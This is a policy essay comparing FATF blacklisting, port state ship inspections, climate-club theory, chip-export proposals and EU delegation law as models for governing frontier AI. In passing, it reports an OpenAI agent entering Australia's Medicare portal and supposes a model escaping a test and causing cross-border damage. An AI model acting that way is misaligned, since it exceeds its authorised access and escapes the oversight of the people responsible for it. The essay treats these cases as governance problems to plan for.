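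In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, the political scientist Julia Morse (2019) calls the process market enforcement. In a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, she described how banks in listed countries lobby their governments for stricter rules to get their country off the list. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad did the same.

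### Listing and new laws

Morse compared when listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, just before the current system of lists began, about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed had such a law, and none of those it later listed did. In her model, a listed country has an almost 100% chance of having a strong law after 60 months, compared with about 25% for an unlisted country. Overall, listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, were slower to do so than many listed countries.

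The countries that started furthest behind overtook the rest, so it's hard to argue that they would have passed the laws anyway. But FATF doesn't choose countries at random, and it tells each one what to change before it can come off its list. Morse's comparison can't fully separate the effect of pressure from banks from the effect of clear instructions and close attention. She found that countries where cross-border banking matters most complied fastest, which fits her explanation. However, she measured whether countries passed laws, not what police or banks do with them.

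### How much money listed countries lose

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund estimated the financial cost of grey-listing. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 81 countries, including 28 that FATF had grey-listed. A country's credit rating or a global crisis can also drive investors away, so the researchers used lasso, a statistical method, to pick the most relevant controls from 2,842 candidates.

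In one study, inflows of capital, such as foreign investment and bank loans, fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time a country was grey-listed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. The estimate drops to 4.8% when the window is one quarter either side of the announcement instead of three. Grey-listing observations made up just 0.7% of the sample, so a few unusual cases could have a large influence on the results.

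Later research at the Inter-American Development Bank found a much smaller effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For an economy that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is $130 million to $260 million, compared with $760 million on the earlier estimate. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list.

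Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether banks respond in this way. They later reran one of Morse's models, which had shown lending by foreign banks falling by about 14%. Missing data had limited her analysis to ten listed countries. When they included 47 listed countries and 88 others, the estimated fall was less than 3% and could easily have been due to chance. They point out that banks use many competing lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so FATF's list may add little to what banks already know. Governments may be changing their laws because they expect banks to punish them, even though banks mostly don't.

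Listing probably has some cost, since Lagarda and Verastegui's two methods give roughly similar estimates, but the IMF figure looks too high. The evidence that governments respond to listing is stronger than the evidence that it hurts them. An AI list would start without FATF's reputation, so governments might wait to see whether anything happened to the first countries on it.

### Laws without results

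Laws against money laundering do little if nobody applies them. FATF removed Panama from its grey list in February 2016 but put it back in June 2019, after reviewing how well the country's rules worked. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* recounts the case and quotes David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, who said that new laws "are rarely being used effectively". Nershi's *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (2024) reports that 96% of countries comply or largely comply with the standard on making money laundering a crime. Yet banks often fail to screen their customers, and banks in some wealthy countries are among the worst.

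Nobody has good figures on how much money criminals launder, so it's hard to tell whether the reviews have reduced it. Morse said that countries with strong laws against terrorist financing later have fewer attacks, but that the laws may not be the cause. Governments that pass such laws often take other steps against terrorism too.

The costs fall mostly on poorer countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of capital was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, partly because of the cost of these checks, and for a time Vanuatu and Nauru had none. Just Security also describes a "grey list induced panic" in which governments restrict charities and campaign groups. FATF acknowledged such side effects in 2021.

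Afronomicslaw (2024) accuses FATF of bias because FATF has never listed Singapore, Luxembourg or Japan, which are among the places that do most to help people hide money. FATF changed its rules that year to focus on its own members, rich countries, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It can also give the poorest countries two years to improve instead of one.

The United States has felt much less pressure. In 2016 FATF gave it the lowest rating for letting people hide who owns a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. The next year the Treasury exempted every American company from the requirement. The United States has never been on the grey list, and it's hard to imagine banks avoiding New York even if the country were listed.

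### How ports check foreign ships

Ships face a different kind of pressure. A ship's flag state, where its owner registers it, has the main duty to keep it safe. But owners can register a ship almost anywhere, and some registries collect the fees and check very little. After the tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments decided to rely less on flag states. In 1982, fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU, which now covers most of Europe's coastal states and Canada.

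A port state can board a foreign ship without the consent of the ship's home country, because a ship in port is in the port state's territory and under its authority. When a Dutch officer boards a Liberian tanker in Rotterdam, the Lotus rule against coercion abroad doesn't apply. The members apply the main safety treaties even to ships from countries that never joined them.

Officers use a shared database to decide which ships to inspect. It gives each ship a risk profile based on its type and age, its record of defects and detentions, and the records of its flag, its operator and the firm that certified it. Under the system introduced in 2011, a high-risk ship is due for inspection every five to six months, a standard one every ten to twelve, and a low-risk one every two to three years. Officers can inspect a ship sooner after an accident or a complaint.

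The Paris MoU ranks flag states by how often their ships fail. It has traditionally taken 7% as the normal share of inspections that end in detention and allowed for luck. If a flag's ships have had N inspections in three years, the limits are

0.07 × N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)).

Under the formula, a flag with 500 inspections goes on the white list if it has about 25 detentions or fewer, the black list if it has about 45 or more, and the grey list otherwise. The formula leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections because their results could too easily be due to chance.

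Officers detain a ship if its defects make it clearly unsafe. It can't leave until the owner has dealt with them, and the owner loses money every day it is held. The 2011 rules also let members ban a ship with a grey or black flag from all their ports for at least three months after a third detention within two or three years. Members could also ban a ship that left while under detention. A better flag means fewer inspections, which gives owners a reason to choose one and registries a reason to get rid of bad ships. For instance, Cyprus published a 51-page analysis of its ships' detentions and asked owners to work on the weak points, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026).

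In 2025 officers inspected ships 16,474 times and found defects in 9,879 of those inspections, or 60%, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. They detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, up from 15 the year before. The Paris MoU (2026) puts the detention rate at 4.18%, compared with 4.03% in 2024. The rate was 3.15% in 2018 (Maritime Professional, *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, 2019).

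The rise doesn't necessarily mean that shipping has become more dangerous. Officers look for risky ships, so the rate also goes up when they get better at finding them. The figures show that members use their powers regularly, but not how much safer the sea has become as a result. Members of the Tokyo MoU, the equivalent group in Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025 and credit them with a fall in accidents that has closely followed the detention rate, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Newer ships and better navigation equipment could have produced some of that fall.

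### What would replace the bank and the port

Both regimes have a standard that outsiders can check, and reviewers who come back. The reviewing countries also control something the other side needs. The consequences of failing follow without another vote, so a country's allies can't easily block them. AI only partly meets these conditions.

| Condition | Money laundering | Ships | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
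| A standard that outsiders can check | Good for laws, weaker for results | Good: officers can test a lifeboat or a pump | Good for reporting rules and test environments, poor for whether a model is safe |
| Repeated review | A full review about every ten years, with follow-up | Every few months to three years | None yet; a review would be needed about once a year |
| A choke point | Access to American and European banks | Access to ports | The largest ones are mostly in American hands |
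| A cost without a vote | Banks raise prices or leave | An officer detains the ship | None yet |

Banks pay attention to FATF partly because their own regulators may fine them if they don't. No similar rule requires companies to consider how well a foreign government supervises its AI developers. Governments would have to create one, and public procurement is the easiest place to start. They could agree that ministries and public hospitals may buy a model from a country that failed its review only if the model passes extra tests. Each government would adopt the rule once, and it would then apply after every review.

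Insurers might also act like banks, by charging more to cover companies that use models from countries that supervise AI badly. But in 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, so insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether.

The EU's market resembles a port, but a ship must enter a port to unload, whereas OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal without OpenAI bringing anything into the country. A country that hosts data centres has something closer to a port, because its officials can enter the buildings and count the chips. Countries that control parts of the chip supply also have a choke point.

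The strongest countries mostly review the others in finance, but the countries that most need reviewing in AI are the United States and China. American companies also own most of the cloud computing that other countries would have to cut off. A hospital in Nairobi may have no good alternative to an American or Chinese model, so it would probably keep buying one whatever reviewers found. Peer pressure is therefore more likely to work on a middle-sized country that wants other governments to trust its AI institute.

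Only the United States and China would have enough AI models to be ranked by test failures, the way ports rank flag states by ship inspections. Ports require at least 30 inspections over three years. By Stanford HAI's count, South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, so at that rate it would have only 15 in three years, even if all of them were tested. Reviewing the national institutes makes more sense.

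### An illustration: reviewing an AI security institute

The review below is invented. It follows FATF's method but takes about six months.

In January, an institute answers a questionnaire about its legal powers, staff, access to models and handling of incidents. Six reviewers from three other institutes check the answers against laws, contracts and a sample of test reports. In March they visit for a week. They interview the institute's staff and the developers it tests, and they read incident files, but they don't see any model weights.

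They also bring a model in which they have planted 20 dangerous weaknesses, and the institute finds 14 (70%). With such a small sample, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so the reviewers use broad grades instead of ranking it against other institutes. Like FATF, they grade powers and results separately.

| Subject | Powers on paper | Results | Evidence for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
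| Access before release | Partial | Moderate | Tested five of the eight frontier models that local developers released |
| Quality of testing | Full | Moderate | Found 14 of the 20 planted weaknesses |
| Warning other countries | Full | Low | The law allows 72 hours, but half the warnings took more than 19 days |
| Independence | Partial | Substantial | Published two reports that the government disliked |

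In May, the government replies to the draft. The other members then meet, and the ratings stand unless two-thirds of those members vote to change them. The reviewed country has no vote, so it can't weaken its own report. The members publish the ratings in June and check the low rating again a year later. If warnings are still slow by then, the procurement rule applies to the country's developers.

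The poor grade for warning other countries is the most useful result, because a review of the law alone would have given the top grade. A country could refuse to take part, as the United States probably would. The others could then publish its name with the ratings left blank, which would be easy for them but might not bother the US government much.

### How to tell whether it works

FATF listed the countries that looked worst, so researchers still disagree about what effect the list had. An AI network could avoid much of this problem by choosing the order of its reviews at random. The international network of AI institutes has ten members, so it could review five in the first year and the other five in the second. At the end of the first year, independent researchers would compare what the institutes in each group do, such as how many models they test before release and how quickly they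 warn a foreign government about an intrusion.

With only ten institutes, the trial could detect only a large effect. If four of the five reviewed institutes improved and one of the other five did, a random draw would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time even if reviews made no difference (26 of the 252 ways to choose five institutes out of ten). If all five reviewed institutes improved and none of the others did, that chance would be 0.4%. Institutes still waiting for their review might also start improving early, which would make the reviews look less effective than they are. If governments passed new reporting laws after their reviews but warnings took as long as before, the trial would show the same problem as in Panama.

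## Does partial membership push AI development elsewhere?

When only some states penalise unsafe developers, those developers have a reason to avoid those states. Economists call the movement of risky activity from places with rules to places without them leakage. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's head, Tshilidzi Marwala, compares AI developers to merchants who dodged a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He fears that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage, but he doesn't name a developer that has moved to avoid such rules.

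A developer can respond to strict rules by moving its work elsewhere, staying out of the market or releasing its models there late. Only moving the work is leakage in the full sense, because it takes the dangerous work out of the regulator's reach. If a company skips a market, people there lose a product, but development continues where it was.

The incentive to move also depends on the type of rule. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, so a company gains little by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco. A limit that applied only to training runs in Europe would give it a much stronger reason to move.

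### Why states stay out, and how a club can respond

States can also benefit from an agreement without joining it. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in a 1994 paper on environmental treaties.

Suppose ten identical countries can each spend 5 on supervising AI developers, and each country that does so makes all ten safer by an amount worth 2. A country acting alone would spend 5 to gain 2, so it doesn't act. If three countries act together, each of the ten gains 6, which leaves the three members with 1 each after costs. A fourth country would have only 3 after costs if it joined, so it stays out and keeps its 6. None of the three members leaves, because the other two would then stop supervising and it would lose its gain of 1. The agreement therefore stops at three members, although every country would gain 15 after costs if all ten joined.

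Barrett found that treaties that no member wants to leave tend to achieve least when the gains from full cooperation are largest. Leakage, in which risky work that members stop moves to other countries, makes this worse. If half of that work moves, each member's effort is worth 1 instead of 2, and members are better off only if there are at least six of them.

In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" as a solution. Its members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In the example above, a country is better off by 3 if it stays out, however many others have joined, so any border penalty worth more than 3 would bring in the other seven one by one. Similarly, in Nordhaus's model of the world economy, only a weak agreement survived without penalties, but small tariffs were enough for a large club. The tariffs worked much less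 well when the club demanded a very high carbon price.

The Montreal Protocol used a penalty of this kind. Its members restricted trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and some products containing them, which gave other countries a reason to join.

An AI club would find it harder to make Nordhaus's tariff work. The tariff works if outsiders depend more on the members' markets than the members depend on theirs, and an AI club without the United States might well be the weaker side. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs, because different rules everywhere are costly and companies can exploit lax rules anywhere. But he also thinks conflicting interests will lead countries to isolate themselves.

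### When a developer would rather comply

The penalties a group of states can impose also determine whether a developer complies. A hypothetical developer has worldwide revenue of €50 billion a year, 20% of it from a region with safety rules, and keeps 40% of its revenue as profit. Complying costs it €1 billion a year.

Regional profit = 0.2 × €50 billion × 0.4 = €4 billion.

The region can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, as under the AI Act, which comes to €1.5 billion. If the developer cares only about money, it complies when the expected penalty is larger than the cost of compliance:

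probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > €1 billion.

The maximum fine is enough to deter developers only if its probability is above two-thirds (1 ÷ 1.5), whereas losing the regional market for a year is enough if its probability is above one-quarter (1 ÷ 4). On these numbers, the European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market is a far stronger deterrent than a fine, if developers believe the Commission would use it.

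The developer won't leave voluntarily, since it would give up €4 billion to save €1 billion in compliance costs. It would leave only if compliance cost more than €4 billion, which limits what the region can demand.

Suppose a second bloc of the same size adopts the same rule. If both accept one set of tests, the developer still pays €1 billion but risks two fines and the loss of two markets, so the necessary probabilities fall by half. If each bloc insists on its own tests and the cost doubles, the probabilities don't fall. A second bloc therefore adds pressure mainly if it recognises the first one's tests.

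The calculation changes more if compliance slows development everywhere. Suppose the rules require months of extra testing before any model is released, and this costs the developer 10% of its €20 billion worldwide profit. Compliance then costs €3 billion in total.

| | Cost of complying | Probability above which the fine is enough | Probability above which losing the market is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
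| One bloc | €1 billion | 67% | 25% |
| Two blocs, one set of tests | €1 billion | 33% | 12.5% |
| Two blocs, separate tests | €2 billion | 67% | 25% |
| One bloc, slower development worldwide | €3 billion | Never enough | 75% |
| Two blocs, one set of tests, slower development worldwide | €3 billion | Never enough | 37.5% |

In the table's two-bloc case, each bloc is equally likely to act. With one bloc, the developer would leave the market if the delay cost it more than 15% of its worldwide profit. With two blocs and shared tests, it would leave only if the delay cost it more than 35%.

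The rules that would improve safety most, such as a long pause before release, are therefore also the most likely to drive companies away from a small group of states. Paperwork and incident reports cost far less and should cause little leakage. The model leaves out several things that could change the result. If the developer left for a year, a rival might take its customers for good, which would make leaving more expensive. Leaving may also not free the developer from the rules. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

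### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has the best data on late releases. Researchers compared the release dates of 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% of the models came out later than in the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Of 68 such cases, the researchers attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

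This offers little support for the leakage argument, because safety rules had little to do with it. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

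Britain is a useful comparison because its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. GovAI's researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, the EU could prevent some delays by giving guidance sooner, without relaxing the law.

Delays also became rarer. From January to May 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain. Britain never waited for the model that led Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers could build on the model from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

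These results need some caution because the researchers relied on public sources to decide why a model was late, and they call their attributions tentative. Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to blame it publicly for delays. The study has also not been formally peer reviewed. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that one of the researchers, John Lidiard, wants governments to weigh the risk of delays when they write AI rules.

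The most dramatic loss of access in 2026 came in June, when Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos after an American order. European rules played no part. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Some want heavy investment in European models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

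On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for access. The wait would have begun in June, so the American order is at least as plausible a cause as the AI Act. GovAI's researchers also suspect that American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

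The AI assistants launched in the autumn are harder to judge. In October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots were available in the United States but largely not in the EU. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, attributed the delays to the EU's strict technology laws. The launches came soon after the Commission gained its powers over AI models in August, but that may be a coincidence, because the EU also has laws on data protection and on opening platforms to competitors. Apple blamed the platform laws when it held back AI features in 2024.

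### Where the computers and researchers are

Europe's small share of the world's AI computing power isn't good evidence of leakage either. The United States led in cloud computing and chip design long before the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021. In a statement that The Decoder quoted from the Science Media Center, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen named more basic reasons for Europe's weakness, including a lack of large data centres and electricity. The AI Act might also have discouraged some investment, but nobody has separated its effect from those of energy prices and access to capital.

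A government's fear of losing access to advanced technology can also draw AI development into a regulated region. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the French developer Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML promised to develop computing capacity in Europe. At the same event, Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. The promised computing capacity still has to be built.

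Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, proposed that the EU persuade Anthropic to move its headquarters there. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the idea unrealistic, partly because Trump would likely retaliate. But it points out that American developers count on European revenue to pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe some leverage.

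OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in Paris and Munich after the AI Act became law, which suggests that AI companies are not generally leaving Europe. But many jobs in such offices are in sales and customer support, so the openings are weak evidence about where companies do their most dangerous research.

### Models that cross borders on their own

Open-weight models cause a different kind of leakage, because people can download and run them in a region even if the developer stays out. Meta has used licence terms to bar companies based in the EU from using some of its open models, but a licence doesn't physically prevent anyone from copying the files.

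The investor Xiaoyin Qu argues that European companies could run Chinese models on their own chips and adapt them with their own data, according to The Decoder. If they did, the EU would have no hosted service to block, but it could still act against those companies. It would have much less leverage over a Chinese developer that earns nothing in Europe, since the penalty in the worked example depends on revenue from the region.

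The size of this problem depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on its capabilities index. That estimate predates the models of 2026, and the lag could differ for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. If the lag were still three months and a rule delayed closed models by a year, Europeans could download open models more capable than the closed ones that had passed the tests. A delay of a few weeks would matter much less.

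Open models limit how long a group of states acting alone can hold back closed ones. Testing is still useful because the most capable models usually appear first under a company's control. Testers can use the time before comparable open models appear to warn governments and help them fix weaknesses in their own systems.

### Certifying states and withholding chips

Two proposals try to solve the leakage problem by giving states something to lose if they stay outside. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would have an International AI Organization certify whole countries instead of companies. It would work in four steps:

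1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's own regulators apply them, and certifies the countries that do.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to them.
4. After a transition period, a country has to enforce these bans itself to keep its own certificate.

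The fourth step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each state would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Here, a country that quietly kept trading with outsiders would risk its own access to the club. Trager and colleagues point out that states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

Leaving inspections to national regulators also means foreign officials don't have to enter leading developers' laboratories. The organisation could provide inspectors for countries that can't afford their own. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares the plan to the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, which also judge how well states regulate.

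The import ban would be very hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car or write its software. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with goods made using ozone-damaging chemicals but no longer containing them, and in 1993 they decided that banning such goods wasn't feasible. AI is spreading into almost every kind of work, so if the United States lacked a certificate, a strict ban could cover most of its exports. A ban on AI services would be easier to enforce, at least against companies that openly sell them.

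Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement avoids the problem by restricting exports of advanced chips instead of imports of products made with AI. It borrows from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material and equipment conditional on safeguards. A country that lost access to chips could regain it by meeting the international agency's standards.

Belfield would introduce chip controls gradually, starting with a registry that needs reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would later require security features inside the chips, such as a way to verify their location. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only as the last step. He estimates that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip, so the restrictions would affect few buyers.

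He expects members to enforce the agreement out of self-interest. A country with costly safety rules wouldn't want to supply a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, where developers could train models without such rules. The risk of leakage therefore gives members a reason to cooperate. This incentive should work well against a small country that wants to attract data centres by offering weak rules.

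Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and might increase tension with China. The agreement could also seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one group of countries deciding who may have a dangerous technology. He expects objections from large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they lack effective safety rules. Export controls also would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, except by limiting how many copies they can run.

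### A chip club without a safety condition

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, already includes many of the countries that Belfield's agreement would need. It began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain signed a non-binding declaration, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* starts from the premise that reliable supply chains are indispensable to the members' economic security.

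Pax Silica grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the EU, India, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among its members in June. That month, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI's opportunities. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members. He notes that critics find it unfocused and too centred on the United States, and question why it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

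On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco. According to the State Department's announcement, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. A News gives the same list and, citing a Financial Times interview with Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did.

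The signatories declare that "economic security is fundamental to national security" and promise to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together. They also plan five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence" and one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The State Department's summary doesn't mention testing for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, or making a country's access to chips depend on how it supervises developers.

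| | Trager and colleagues' certification | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit of joining | Open trade in AI and in goods made with it | Access to the most advanced chips | Closer ties to American-led supply chains |
| Safety condition | National rules that meet common standards | National rules that meet common standards, plus chip tracking | None announced |
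| Penalty for staying out | Import bans and possibly chip controls | No large shipments of the most advanced chips | None announced |
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | Non-binding declarations, with working groups planned |

Pax Silica shows that governments will form a club around chips when they expect to gain from it. Belfield says the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain, and all five take part in Pax Silica in some form. They could add a safety condition later, perhaps starting with a duty to report incidents to one another. But the United States leads the group and opposes most binding rules on AI, so under the present administration it is more likely to use any condition against China than to accept one for its own companies.

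### How to find out whether rules drive developers away

The most useful evidence will come from what developers do now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, which gives researchers a clear starting date.

Researchers could continue GovAI's comparison for several years and separate the models that fall under the Act's strictest rules from those that don't. If only the first group began to arrive later in the EU than in Britain, the Act would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to exclude models restricted by the US government, or they would attribute delays caused by those restrictions to the Act.

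Detecting a moderate effect would take several years of data, unless companies released models much more often. GovAI's dataset averages about 47 releases a year. At the past rate of 11%, around five of them would be late or missing in the EU, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to ten.

Delayed releases wouldn't prove that development had moved, so researchers would also need to track where companies train their models and employ their safety and research staff. Epoch AI's data on data centres could provide some of this information. In a similar 2019 study of the EU's carbon market, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the market had driven manufacturing emissions abroad. But companies had received many of their emission permits for free, which made it cheaper to stay.

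Developers can move an AI training run more easily than a steelworks, so the carbon result may not apply to AI. A rule on training itself would provide a much clearer test. Suppose France required outside approval for training runs above a certain size, and Mistral then moved its largest runs to a country without that rule. Researchers could compare the timing of the move with electricity prices and chip supplies in both countries to help judge whether the rule caused it.

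## How much power may states lawfully hand over?

States need a common body with some power of its own to certify countries, audit chips or order a developer to withdraw a model. Governments can't always create one when they want to, because constitutions and treaties limit the powers they may hand over. Governments also keep many powers they could lawfully share, so when they object to delegation on legal grounds, the real reason is often political.

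### Why states delegate and how they keep control

Economists describe delegation as a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a homeowner, hires an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and has his own interests. The homeowner gains the builder's skill but has to guard against overcharging and shoddy work. When states set up a common body, they are the principals and the body is their agent.

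The political scientists Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney applied this idea to international organisations in a 2006 book. States delegate partly to get expertise that each would struggle to afford alone, partly to have someone neutral settle their disputes, and partly to bind themselves. A government may sincerely promise to supervise its developers strictly, then relent when one of them threatens to cut jobs. The promise is more believable if somebody else enforces it.

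Even governments that want to bind themselves usually keep a way out through vetoes, control over budgets, short mandates or a right to leave, all of which weaken enforcement.

Suppose ten states each object to 5% of proposed enforcement decisions, independently of one another. If every state has a veto, the chance that a decision passes is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60,

so the body loses 40% of its decisions. If seven votes are enough, it loses about 0.1%. The real effect of a veto is worse, because the state whose developer is accused can block the case every time.

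Governments can also weaken an international body by blocking appointments or withholding money. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal body from 2017, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a case. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, lost more than a fifth of its budget when the United States stopped paying in 2011 over the admission of Palestine. An AI regulator that got most of its money from the United States would have a strong reason to be lenient with American developers.

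A short mandate gives opponents a regular chance to close a body down. The UN Security Council had to renew its panel of experts on North Korean sanctions every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, after the panel had looked into reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

Withdrawal is harder to prevent, but a treaty can make it less useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw. A frontier training run can take about that long, so an AI treaty with the same notice period would let a state leave shortly after inspectors became suspicious and finish the run almost undisturbed. A notice period of a year or two would keep inspectors on site until well after most runs had ended.

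### What an EU agency may decide

The EU's main limit on delegation comes from a 1950s dispute about scrap metal. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, made steel companies pay into a fund that kept the price of imported scrap in line with European prices. Its executive, the High Authority, delegated the running of the scheme to two private bodies in Brussels. Two Italian companies, both called Meroni, sued after receiving demands for payment without the supporting figures.

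The Community's court annulled the demands in 1958. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, explains that the High Authority would have had to give reasons and publish data if it had exercised these powers itself, so it couldn't free the Brussels bodies from those duties. The judges went further than the companies had asked and held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court could check against objective criteria, because wide discretion would let an outside body make policy in place of the institutions the treaty had made responsible.

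EU lawmakers tested this limit in 2012, when they let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they don't own, hoping to profit when the price falls. Britain, then a member, argued that this gave ESMA political discretion. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, who advised the judges, also wanted the power annulled, but because he thought it went beyond harmonising national laws, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013).

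The judges upheld the power in January 2014. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) sets out the conditions that persuaded them:

- There must be a threat to financial markets or stability, with effects across borders.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have failed to deal with the threat.
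- ESMA must consult the EU's board on systemic financial risk and notify the national authorities concerned.
- ESMA must review each measure at least every three months, so it can only be temporary.

Within those limits ESMA is powerful because its measures override those of national regulators. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* calls the judgment disappointing, partly because the ruling is so brief and doesn't fully answer the Advocate General.

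By analogy, a separate EU agency for AI could probably order a developer to disconnect a model for up to three months if the model had escaped from a test and was causing damage in several countries, and no national authority had stopped it. The agency probably couldn't decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept in return for AI's benefits, because EU law leaves choices between competing aims to the institutions that the treaties created.

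A later case offers another model. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, decided to sell Spain's Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro. The European Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors sued, and in 2024 the Court of Justice held that they had to challenge the Commission's approval rather than the Board's decision, because the technical and political choices were too closely linked to separate.

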